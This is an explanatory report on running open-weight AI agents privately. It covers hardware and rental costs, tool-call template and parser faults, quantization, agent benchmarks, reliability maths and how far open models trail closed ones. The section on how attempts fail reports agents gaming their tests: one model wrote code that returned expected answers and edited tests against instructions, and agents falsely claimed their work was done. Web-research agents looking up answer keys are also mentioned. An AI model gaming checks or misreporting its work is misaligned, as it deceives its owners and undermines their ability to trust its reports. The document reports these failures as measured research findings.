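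| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 13.8 GB | 65.2 GB | 1.4 to 1.56 TB |
| Cache for one full window | 3.2 GB | 4.8 GB | up to about 29 GB |
| GPUs needed | one 24 GB consumer card | one 80 GB H100 | eight B300s (288 GB each) or sixteen H200s (141 GB each) |

At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 TB. The Chinese technology journalist 问舟 (2026) gives the same figure, and 5.6 TB at 16 bits, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The real requirement is probably closer to the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3, which has the same number of parameters. According to K3's model card on Hugging Face, Moonshot leaves the attention layers, the shared experts and some smaller parts unquantized. The cache figure in the table is also K3's. K3.1 Pro may need less cache because Moonshot replaced some full-attention layers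 with sparse ones.

Dividing 1.56 TB by each card's memory gives a minimum of 20 H100s, 12 H200s or 6 B300s. Data centres usually rent these cards in servers of eight, and conversations also need memory, so one server of B300s is the smallest convenient choice. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for K3, which makes sense for a company with many users but is far more than one owner needs.

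### Why a very large model can still be fast

To write a token, the GPU has to read every parameter used to compute it. When a server handles only one conversation, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the speed cannot exceed the memory's bandwidth divided by the size of the active parameters. An H100 reads about 3,350 GB per second. The larger gpt-oss model uses roughly 5 GB of weights per token, which limits it to about 670 tokens per second. If it used all its parameters for every token, the GPU would have to read 65 GB each time, and the limit would be about 50 tokens per second.

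Measured speeds are well below these limits but follow the same pattern. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) measured 128 tokens per second for gpt-oss-120b and 178 for gpt-oss-20b on H100 hardware. The larger model has 5.6 times as many total parameters but only 1.4 times as many active ones, and it took 1.4 times as long per token.

Keeping the inactive experts on a disk would save memory but make the model far too slow. K3.1 Pro's 104 billion active parameters take up 52 GB at 4 bits. A fast solid-state drive reads about 7 GB per second, so loading those parameters from disk would take more than seven seconds for each token.

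Some small models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, are "dense", meaning they have no experts and use every parameter for every token. At 4 bits, Qwen3.8-27B needs about a fifth of gpt-oss-120b's memory but reads nearly three times as much data per token. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) reports 89 tokens per second for a 3-bit version on a single workstation card. With 64,000 tokens in context, the speed fell to 71 because the card also has to read the cache.

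### The monthly bill

GPU rental prices differ widely between providers and change often. The estimates below assume round prices per GPU and a month of 730 hours, and they scale in proportion to the price a provider quotes.

| Model and hardware | Assumed price per GPU-hour | Calculation | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, one 24 GB consumer card | $0.40 | 1 × 0.40 × 730 | $292 |
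| gpt-oss-120b, one H100 | $2.50 | 1 × 2.50 × 730 | $1,825 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, eight B300s | $6.00 | 8 × 6.00 × 730 | $35,040 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 B300s | $6.00 | 64 × 6.00 × 730 | $280,320 |

Someone who already owns the consumer card pays only for power. A card that draws 350 watts all month uses about 256 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $77 at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Renting a server for the largest model saves money only if there is steady work for it. The 300-call task of mixed searching and coding estimated earlier would cost about $52 on Moonshot's service at K3's launch prices, including $2 for the model's output. A month's rent for the eight-GPU server would cover 670 such tasks, or 22 a day. Below that volume, running K3.1 Pro privately costs more than using the hosted version, and the extra money pays for privacy and control.

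### How a tool call breaks

Enough memory does not guarantee a working agent, because the server must also convert the conversation into the exact text format the model was trained on, and convert the model's text back into tool calls. For gpt-oss, the format is called Harmony. OpenAI warns that the models will not work correctly without it. A call for the weather looks like this, with words in capitals in place of the format's special markers:

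```text
START assistant CHANNEL commentary to=functions.get_weather
FORMAT json MESSAGE {"location": "San Francisco"} CALL
```

The harness uses the channel to identify what kind of text follows. Reasoning goes to a channel named analysis, tool calls go to commentary, and the answer for the user goes to final. The last marker ends the message and signals the harness to run the function.

This call comes from OpenAI's documentation. A strict harness would reject it because it names get_weather, while the tool list in the same example declares get_current_weather.

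The first thing that can go wrong is the chat template, a small program published with the weights that combines the messages and markers into one text. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, published by vLLM, describes an attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM's widely used program for serving models. The self-hosted copy produced 218 valid tool calls on a set of requests for which Moonshot's service produced about 1,290. The template used a setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn, but it did not declare that setting by name. vLLM passes on only declared settings as a security measure, so it silently dropped this one. The text then ended after the user's message, and the model continued in ordinary prose instead of calling a tool.

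A second template fault affected earlier messages that had no text. vLLM turned the empty text into a list, and the template printed that list into the conversation as code. Templates for other models have had problems too. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user of gpt-oss-120b lists where the published template departs from OpenAI's description of Harmony, mostly in tool calls.

The parser, which finds the tool calls in the model's output, can also fail. Kimi K2 labels each call with an identifier such as "functions.search:2". If an earlier message from another system contained a shorter label, the model sometimes copied that format and wrote "search:2". vLLM's parser required the full stop, so it raised an error and discarded an otherwise correct call. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming old labels before the model reads them. If a parser misses a call, the whole task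 can end, because a harness stops when it receives a message without a tool call. In *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer reports that on questions that needed five or more calls, the harness eventually treated a raw Harmony call as the final answer.

After Moonshot and the vLLM engineer had fixed the templates, the self-hosted K2 made 1,325 calls, of which 1,007 were valid. In many of the other 318, the model called a tool that was not available in that request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with constrained decoding, which allows only tokens that can lead to a call to a permitted tool with correctly formed arguments. vLLM did not yet have this safeguard for K2.

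The server or harness can also drop the model's earlier reasoning, which must be kept for Kimi K3 but should be left out for gpt-oss. Moonshot's own service checks that customers send the reasoning back, but on a private server the owner has to make sure of this.

### The same weights on different servers

Moonshot AI built the *K2 Vendor Verifier* to measure how much these faults matter. It sends 4,000 requests to each deployment of a model and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. It measures how often the deployment calls a tool in the same situations as Moonshot's service does, and what share of the deployment's calls fit the tool's declared format. The table gives the second measure for two models in November 2025.

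| Deployment | Kimi K2, September 2025 version (% valid) | Kimi K2 Thinking (% valid) |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | 100 | 100 |
| Fireworks | 100 | 100 |
| DeepInfra | 100 | 86.9 |
| SGLang | 73.1 | 95.5 |
| vLLM | 76.0 | 87.2 |
| Together | 72.0 | 84.6 |

Most people running models on their own servers would use SGLang or vLLM. Between an eighth and a quarter of the tool calls made through them were invalid, except with K2 Thinking on SGLang, where about one in 22 was. Some hosts scored 100 percent with the same weights, so the model did not cause the errors. DeepInfra scored 100 percent with one model and 87 percent with the other, which suggests that each new release needs its own debugging.

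A correctly formatted tool call can still come at the wrong time. Moonshot's service agreed with itself on when to call a tool about 84 percent of the time, because the model's output is partly random, so the company regards anything above 80 percent as acceptable. The host Groq formatted every call correctly but agreed with Moonshot 69.5 percent of the time. Nebius, another host, agreed 50.6 percent of the time and made half as many calls as Moonshot.

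An invalid call does not always make a task fail, because most harnesses return an error and let the model try again. Without retries, an agent whose calls are valid 76 percent of the time would make ten valid calls in a row only 6 percent of the time.

These results are a year old, and developers of serving software have since fixed many of the faults. Moonshot now gives these developers early access to new models. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a later test suite that adds long mathematics problems, image tests and software repair. The full suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot traced many of the poor scores that users reported for K2 Thinking to wrong sampling settings, which control how random the output is.

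Before evaluating GLM-5.2 on rented GPUs, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test, as described in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). This check can reveal a wrong setting or a damaging quantization, but a question-answering test would not reveal a faulty tool parser.

### What fewer bits cost an agent

Quantization is the easiest way to fit a model onto a smaller machine, and it can look harmless on question-answering tests. Kim compares versions of Qwen3.8-27B on AIME, a school mathematics competition, and on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks averaging about 150 tool calls each.

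| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | Bits per parameter | AIME (%) | DeepSWE tasks solved, relative to the 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 97.7 | 100% |
| Unsloth UD-IQ4_XS | 4.16 | not given | 90% |
| GSQ-RCO | 3.0 | 96.9 | 63% |
| Unsloth UD-IQ2_XS | 2.27 | not given | 32% |
| NariQ | 3.0 | 98.3 | 107% |
| NariQ | 2.5 | 96.5 | 105% |
| NariQ | 2.0 | 86.0 | 75% |

The 3-bit GSQ-RCO version lost less than one point in mathematics but more than a third of its successes on long software tasks. Kim suspects the software losses are so large because people usually choose the rounding that best preserves the model's predictions on short pieces of web text, which look nothing like an agent's work. NariQ instead preserves predictions for tokens the original model generated during agent sessions, and ignores errors in predicting tool results.

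With this method, the 3-bit version (10.1 GB) and the 2.5-bit version (8.4 GB) did as well as the original, within the margin of chance. Kim's company made the files and tried each DeepSWE task once, on a single model. The results for the rival files come from another company's harness, so the comparison between methods is approximate, but the loss in the older 3-bit files is too large for the difference in harness to explain.

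Quantizing a model to 4 bits usually preserves its final score, but the agent may make more mistakes along the way. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested quantized agents on τ²-bench, a simulated customer service test. Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 66.7 percent on the telecom tasks at 16 bits and 65.4 percent at 4 bits, but the share of its calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent. The score barely reflects these errors because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per task. When the researchers counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

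Nearly all the mistakes were ones Gemma already made at 16 bits, but they became more frequent. Qwen3.6-27B hardly ever called a missing tool at either 16 or 4 bits. At 8 bits, neither model got measurably worse. Someone choosing a model to quantize can therefore learn a lot from how many bad calls the original makes. Those errors are a bigger concern when the harness or the task tolerates few of them.

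In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) also found that behaviour changed while scores stayed about the same. Before one kind of 4-bit quantization, a 7-billion-parameter coding model solved 17 problems on the first try and 10 after running and revising its code. Afterwards, it solved none on the first try and 25 after revision. These older models solved at most 14 percent of the problems, so the study could have missed a moderate loss. The largest model's score fell from 13.9 to 10.7 percent, and the researchers could not rule out chance.

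Other results on quantization are less reassuring. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), a 2025 study by Dong and colleagues found that 4-bit models lost only 1 to 3 percent on planning and tool use but 10 to 15 percent on realistic applications. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) tested how well two small models recover from a failed tool. Depending on the prompt, the 8-bit version of one model scored from 50 points worse to 35 points better than the 4-bit version, so a result from a single prompt is weak evidence.

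Below 3 bits, ordinary quantization methods fail badly. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three small models on tool use in Polish. The best of them succeeded on 72 percent of tasks at 3 bits and 4.5 percent at 2 bits.

### What a personal computer can do

In late 2026, Qwen3.8-27B is among the strongest agent models that fit on one graphics card. At about 4 bits per weight, its weights take 14 GB. Each token in the context adds 65,536 bytes to the cache, so the 92,000 tokens of a typical DeepSWE task need another 6 GB, and the total fits on a 24 GB card. A full window of 262,144 tokens would need 17 GB for the cache alone, more than the weights. In November, *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local* (Meswani, 2026) announced that Microsoft had built the model into a product for programming on a developer's own hardware.

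Shortening the context window saves memory but hurts some models more than others. *You don't need long context* (2026) limited several quantized models to 16,000 tokens and condensed the history whenever it reached 12,000. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0 to 3.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room left to make progress. Qwen3.6-27B also scored lower on SWE-bench Verified but kept its score on Terminal-Bench.

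Small models have improved quickly. In August 2025, gpt-oss-20b resolved 60.7 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.6-27B reached 77.2 percent in 2026, one point more than the company's previous flagship, which has 397 billion parameters. Gemma is weaker as an agent. In tests by Jang and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B completed 66.7 percent of the telecom tasks at full precision, while Qwen3.6-27B completed 96.3 percent.

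The newest rival is Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines released on 20 November 2026. It has 26.4 billion parameters, 3.4 billion of them active, and needs about 20 GB, according to KIberblick's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports a speed of about 200 tokens per second on two older gaming cards. The model beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks but did worse in the first independent test of real coding work, where it read the code but edited no files.

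The largest open-weight models are still clearly better at long tasks. The scores below come from the Qwen team's model card and from Moonshot.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) | DeepSWE 1.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 14 GB | 63.4 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 GB | 73.0 | 42.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 372 GB | not given | 66.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.4 TB | 88.3 | 67.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.4 TB | not given | 75.5 |
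| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | not given | not given | 77.0 |

Qwen3.8-27B solves 42 percent of the DeepSWE tasks and K3.1 Pro about 75 percent. The developers used different harnesses, but this probably explains little of the gap. K3 scored almost the same in Moonshot's harness and in a simple public one, and Qwen3.8-27B solved 39 percent in Kim's own run.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash may make a cluster unnecessary for some work. Its predecessor, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters, which take up 142 GB at 4 bits. If the new version is the same size, it fits on one B300, at about $4,400 a month by the prices assumed above. It matches K3.1 Pro on DeepSWE but scores only 42.3 percent against 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder test of terminal work. It also trails by 10 points on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks. The eight-GPU server is therefore worth its price mainly for the longest and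 hardest jobs. For ordinary software repairs, one large data-centre GPU may do as well, and a gaming card can handle a good share of them.

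## How often the agents finish their tasks

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 steps without an error (0.99^100). At 99.9 percent per step, the chance is 90 percent.

| Steps | 99% per step | 99.9% per step | 99.99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

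Agents can finish long tasks, even though these figures, taken literally, would make success almost impossible. Kimi K2.6 made more than 4,000 tool calls in its 12-hour programming demonstration. If each call had carried a 1 percent risk of ruining the job, a run that long would succeed about once in 300 quadrillion attempts. If K2.6 made mistakes, nearly all of them must have been repairable.

An agent is much more likely to finish a task if it can fix its own errors. One that errs on 1 percent of its steps, but notices and fixes nine errors out of ten, leaves one lasting error per 1,000 steps, which moves it from the first column of the table to the second. An agent can notice an error when the environment gives a signal, such as a failing test or a missing file, but some errors give no signal. In the guesthouse task, moving Ms Okafor to a room with stairs returns the same confirmation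 as moving her to the right room.

Other errors are obvious but permanent, such as a payment to the wrong account or a deleted file with no backup. If one error in ten is permanent, an agent that repairs all the others has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps. Errors also depend on each other. An agent that misreads the request at step 3 may carry out the next 97 steps correctly and still fail. The per-step rate is therefore hard to measure and of limited use, so researchers usually score whole tasks.

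### Average success and consistency

An agent with an average success rate of 80 percent may have an 80 percent chance of solving each task, or it may always solve the same 80 percent of tasks and never solve the rest.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| All of 3 attempts at a task succeed | 51% | 80% |
| All of 8 attempts succeed | 17% | 80% |
| At least one of 3 attempts succeeds | 99% | 80% |

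Agent B is better to run unsupervised because its owner can learn which tasks to give it. Agent A may fail tomorrow at a job it did correctly today. If it does one job every weekday, it has only a 33 percent chance of finishing the week without a failure.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the estimates for that task are

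pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^3 is 20/56, or 36 percent. Simply cubing the success rate would give 42 percent, which is slightly too high on average because the rate is itself only an estimate.

In the first tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was about 25 percent. An agent with a 61 percent chance of completing each task would have had a pass^8 of 2 percent, so GPT-4o was reliable on some tasks and erratic on others.

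Open-weight models still show this pattern. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *E-Bench*, gave 11 models 323 tasks in simulated versions of a mobile game, a music service and a meeting planner. They ran each task three times and compared the final database with the correct one. Kimi K3 came first with an average of 73.8 percent. Its pass@3 was 87.6 percent and its pass^3 was 58.8 percent, which together show how the tasks divide up:

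| Kimi K3's result in three attempts | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 190 | 58.8% |
| Solved once or twice | 93 | 28.8% |
| Never solved | 40 | 12.4% |

More than a quarter of the tasks were therefore ones K3 could do, but not reliably. Scores rose when the agents could also write and run code, but the best pass^3 stayed below 70 percent.

Repeated runs of an identical test probably understate how unreliable agents are in real use. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) criticises other tool-use benchmarks for reporting single runs under idealised conditions, and adds altered inputs and deliberate tool faults. Agents face both in real use, since two customers rarely word a request the same way and online services sometimes fail.

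### How the time horizon depends on the success rate

Another way to describe an agent is by the length of task it can handle. The evaluation organisation METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its success rate. The chance of success at a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50 percent time horizon, because p is exactly one half when t equals h. The exponent β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To find the length at which the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, set p to 0.8:

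(t/h)^β = 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4

t = h · 4^(−1/β)

The 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon when β = 1, half when β = 2, and about an eighth when β = 0.65.

DeepSeek-R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, had a 50 percent horizon of 31.2 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 3.75 minutes in METR's evaluation. The ratio is 8.3, so β is ln 4 / ln 8.3, or about 0.65. The same curve puts its 90 percent horizon at roughly a minute and its 99 percent horizon at under two seconds. The 99 percent figure is an extrapolation far beyond what the data can support, since METR's confidence interval for the 80 percent horizon alone runs from 1.1 to 11.5 minutes. Still, the curve shows why a 50 percent horizon of half an hour is a poor guide to how the model will do on work that has to succeed nearly every time.

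R1-0528 failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than it would have with a constant risk of a fatal error in each minute of work. Constant risk would have made its 80 percent horizon 10 minutes, longer than it actually was. The fitted curve gives it a 20 percent chance of completing a 4.3-hour task, compared with 0.3 percent under constant risk. The difference from constant risk is probably because length is only a rough guide to difficulty, so a model that can do some tasks of several hours cannot do some five-minute ones.

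### Customer service

In one retail task from τ-bench, a language model plays a customer named Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order. Davis prefers whichever option saves more money but wants to hear both amounts. The agent has to look up the order, work out the savings, explain the rule and make the change. It passes if the only change in the database is the return of the water bottle and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

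This check is fast and needs no judging model, but it misses some rule violations. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could still pass if it issued the return without asking Davis for the confirmation that the shop's rules require.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom company where the simulated customer also has tools. The agent cannot change a setting on the customer's phone, so it has to explain to the customer what to do. Agents scored significantly lower than in a version where they worked alone.

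In July 2025, Moonshot reported in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* that Kimi K2 scored 66.1 percent on τ²-bench. *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights* reports that by November, Kimi K2 Thinking had reached 93 percent on the benchmark's telecom tasks when Artificial Analysis ran it, six points ahead of the next models. The two figures cover different parts of the benchmark, so the gain is only approximate. Since then, even Qwen3.6-27B has passed 96 percent on the telecom tasks, which leaves little room to distinguish good models by their scores.

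According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), the latest release of τ²-bench corrects more than 75 airline and retail tasks. Some failures in older results on those two parts were therefore probably caused by errors in the tasks.

### Work across several applications

Toolathlon, a benchmark from October 2025, has 108 tasks in 32 applications, including Google Calendar, Notion and the database service BigQuery. An agent needs about 20 rounds of tool calls per task on average, and a separate script for each task checks the final state of the applications. In runs by the benchmark's developers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 38.6 percent of the tasks and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, completed 20.1 percent. Two months later, DeepSeek reported 35.2 percent for V3.2.

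Independent results on newer tests of this kind show continued improvement. AutomationBench-AA measures the share of a task's objectives that an agent achieves in simulated business software without breaking a rule. When Artificial Analysis ran the test, Kimi K3 scored 58 percent and K3.1 Pro scored 73 percent (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

Longer office projects remain hard for every model. AA-Briefcase, from the same evaluator, tests whether agents can produce finished spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of input files. Its tasks are private, so developers cannot have trained on them. In July 2026, K3 met 51 percent of the grading criteria, according to Artificial Analysis, second only to Claude Fable 5 with 56 percent. Work that meets only half the criteria would need close supervision, although some of the criteria are surely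 minor.

### Terminal work

A Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction, an isolated computer that the agent operates by typing commands, and tests that check the result. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks in fields such as software, machine learning, security and hardware. Agents get up to eight hours per task, but frontier models rarely use all of it, according to Terminal-Bench. The score is the share of tasks solved, generally averaged over several runs.

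| Model | Weights | In Moonshot's comparison (%) | Run by Artificial Analysis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 66.4 | not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 65.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 58.2 | not given |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | open | 42.3 | not given |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 41.8 | not given |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | closed | not given | 65.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | not given | 64.1 |
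| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | closed | not given | 64 |
| Kimi K3 | open | not given | 13 |

The figures in Moonshot's column come from several sources rather than a single controlled test. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot ran its own model at maximum reasoning effort, mostly in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. It took rivals' scores partly from public leaderboards and other companies' publications and partly from its own runs. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, which puts K3.1 Pro first, is the better evidence because one outside tester ran all the models.

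The ranking of the top models still means little. With 66 tasks, each is worth 1.5 points, so K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 are less than half a task apart in Moonshot's comparison. Test conditions can change a score by more than that. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports 70.6 percent for that model, more than six points above the independent result.

Progress since mid-2025 is hard to express in one number because the tasks keep changing. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 47.1 percent on an early version of Terminal-Bench, according to LLM Stats. K3 scored 88.3 percent on version 2.1 but 13 percent on the harder version 4.0. K3.1 Pro, released three months after K3, scored 67 percent on the same version.

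Some of that jump may reflect better use of the token limit, since a model that runs out of tokens fails a task even if it could otherwise have solved it. Terminal-Bench's developers found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes exceeded its maximum output, and that it used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet 5 scored 10.3 percent and its successor scored 70.6 percent, a jump similar to Moonshot's.

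The models are less successful at some other terminal work. Terminal-Bench-Science consists of 70 tasks from scientists' own research. In runs by the benchmark's team, Kimi K3 solved 7.1 percent, GLM-5.3 8.1 percent and Claude Opus 5 30 percent. Moonshot reports 38.1 percent for K3.1 Pro and 68.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

### Web research

Each BrowseComp task requires a long search for one short answer, which a grader compares with the reference answer. Zhipu reported a score of 26.4 percent for GLM-4.5 in July 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about twice that in December, and more when the harness cleared old tool calls. 问舟 reproduces a comparison from Moonshot in which K3.1 Pro scores 92.1 percent, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 91.5 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 at 90.8 percent.

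These figures come from the developers, and an agent with web access can sometimes find the answer key. On a different benchmark, about financial documents, Moonshot gave runs by rival models a score of zero when they had looked up the reference answers. BrowseComp also covers only the research that is easiest to grade, questions with one correct answer. Such questions do not test whether an agent can weigh conflicting sources or tell that it has missed something.

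### How attempts fail

Studies of failed attempts describe a fairly small set of recurring mistakes. These studies cover particular models and tests, and some of the best descriptions are of closed models, so they are a better guide to what goes wrong than to how often it happens.

Wrong tool arguments are the most visible mistakes. In τ-bench, if the agent enters a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, the tool returns an error and the agent can try again. For airline bookings, the agent also has to calculate how many bags the passenger must pay for, but the booking tool accepts any number. The agent is therefore likely to correct a wrong payment method before the task ends, but not a wrong bag count.

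Agents also stop early. In E-Bench, 197 of the 323 tasks require the agent to collect all the relevant data before it acts. In one, the agent must find the songs in a user's favourites that are no longer available. If it reads only the first page of the list before starting work, it can produce a plausible playlist with half the songs missing. GPT-4o had similar trouble in τ-bench with requests that had more than one part. A harness that ends the run at the first message without a tool call does so whether the agent has finished or given up.

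Agents also make the opposite mistake of continuing without making progress. AutoGPT's repeated searches were an early example, and DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes rechecks its work until it runs out of context. METR allowed R1-0528 eight million tokens per attempt, and its preliminary analysis suggested that allowing more would not help much, so most of the failed attempts were probably stuck.

False reports of success are more dangerous, because the owner may not check the work. METR ran each model 1,048 times and confirmed 15 attempts by R1-0528 to cheat the scoring (about 1.4 percent of runs), compared with 2 by the original R1. Most often the agents wrote code that returned the answers the tests expected, or edited the tests despite instructions not to. None of these attempts earned a full score. The counts exclude cases where an agent didn't try to cheat but wrongly reported that its work was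 done. On Moonshot's internal test of false claims, which uses deliberately difficult prompts, the error rate fell from 23.4 to 8.3 percent with K3.1 Pro.

Finally, an agent can stop pursuing the goal or ignore a condition attached to it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists rule violations and misunderstood intentions among the typical failures in customer service. In a long task, the original instruction may be hundreds of thousands of tokens back, or remain only in a summary. An agent that looks for a step-free room for Ms Okafor but ignores the limit of 20 euros can complete every remaining step correctly and still book a room that exceeds the limit.

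### Whether a cheap model can simply try again

A cheaper model might make up for a lower success rate with more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent that succeeds half the time would have an 87.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and about a 97 percent chance in five. For this to work in practice, the attempts have to be independent, there has to be a way to identify a successful one, and the failed ones must do no lasting harm.

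The E-Bench results cast doubt on the assumption that repeated attempts are independent. From K3's average success rate of 73.8 percent, the formula that assumes independence predicts that three attempts would solve 98.2 percent of the tasks and leave about 6 unsolved, but K3 left 40 unsolved. The formula goes wrong because it applies one average to tasks of very different difficulty. The correct failure rate is the average of (1 − p)^n across tasks, where p is the success rate on each task and n is the number of attempts. This rate is never lower than the one the formula gives. Retrying helps with the 93 tasks that K3 solved some of the time, but not with tasks beyond its ability.

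The need for a verifier is a tighter limit. Suppose the agent keeps trying until a check accepts its work, and the check accepts every correct result but also a share f of the wrong ones. The probability that the accepted result is correct is then

p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

| Success rate per attempt (p) | Accepted results that are correct, if the check passes 10% of wrong ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | 91% |
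| 20% | 71% |
| 5% | 34% |

Retrying cannot raise these figures, and it works worst on the hardest tasks, where it looks most attractive. An agent with a 5 percent success rate produces so many wrong results that the few that pass the check outnumber the correct ones. A person could check the results instead, but the agent would then be working under supervision.

If f is the share of failed attempts that do permanent damage, the same formula gives the chance that the agent succeeds before causing any. Software developers can avoid most of this risk by running each attempt on a fresh copy of the project and keeping only the version that passes. This doesn't work for payments or emails to customers, which take effect only when they are actually sent.

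Open-weight models also cost more per attempt than their reputation suggests. K3 cost more to run on AA-Briefcase than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. Moonshot has since cut its prices by a third, and K3.1 Pro now costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5 but the same as Sonnet 5.5. K3 compares better on BrowseComp, where Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* puts its cost at $2.03 per question, half that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

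Retrying is therefore useful for software repairs that thorough tests can check, and for searches whose answers are easy to confirm. It helps little in customer service, because the customer has already read the first answer and the agent may already have issued a refund.

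## How far open-weight agents trail closed ones

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag as the number of days since a closed model that scored at least as high first became publicly available. That model was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released at the start of September. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. By the same measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

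Other estimates for 2026 range from just over one month to ten months. They differ in the tests they use, the dates they count from and the closed models they include.

### Counting back to an equal score

An open-weight model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model replaces it. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, with 337 points against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, and its lag had grown to 93 days. If a new open-weight leader came out every 100 days, each 64 days behind at release, someone who always ran the newest one would be 114 days behind on average. Kimi K3's lag falls from 95 days to 84 if its release is dated from the opening of Moonshot's paid service, but people who run the model themselves had to wait for the weights.

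The estimated lag depends on which closed model is used for comparison, because models improve in jumps and their scores rarely match exactly. On an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). K2.6 is therefore five months behind if compared with Gemini 3 Pro, or more than eight if compared with GPT-5. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) prefers to fit a trend line to each group of models and measure the distance between the lines. This avoids having to choose a comparison model, but it also obscures real changes in the pace of improvement.

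Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on its index. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about the same 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the same gap in ability can represent different amounts of time.

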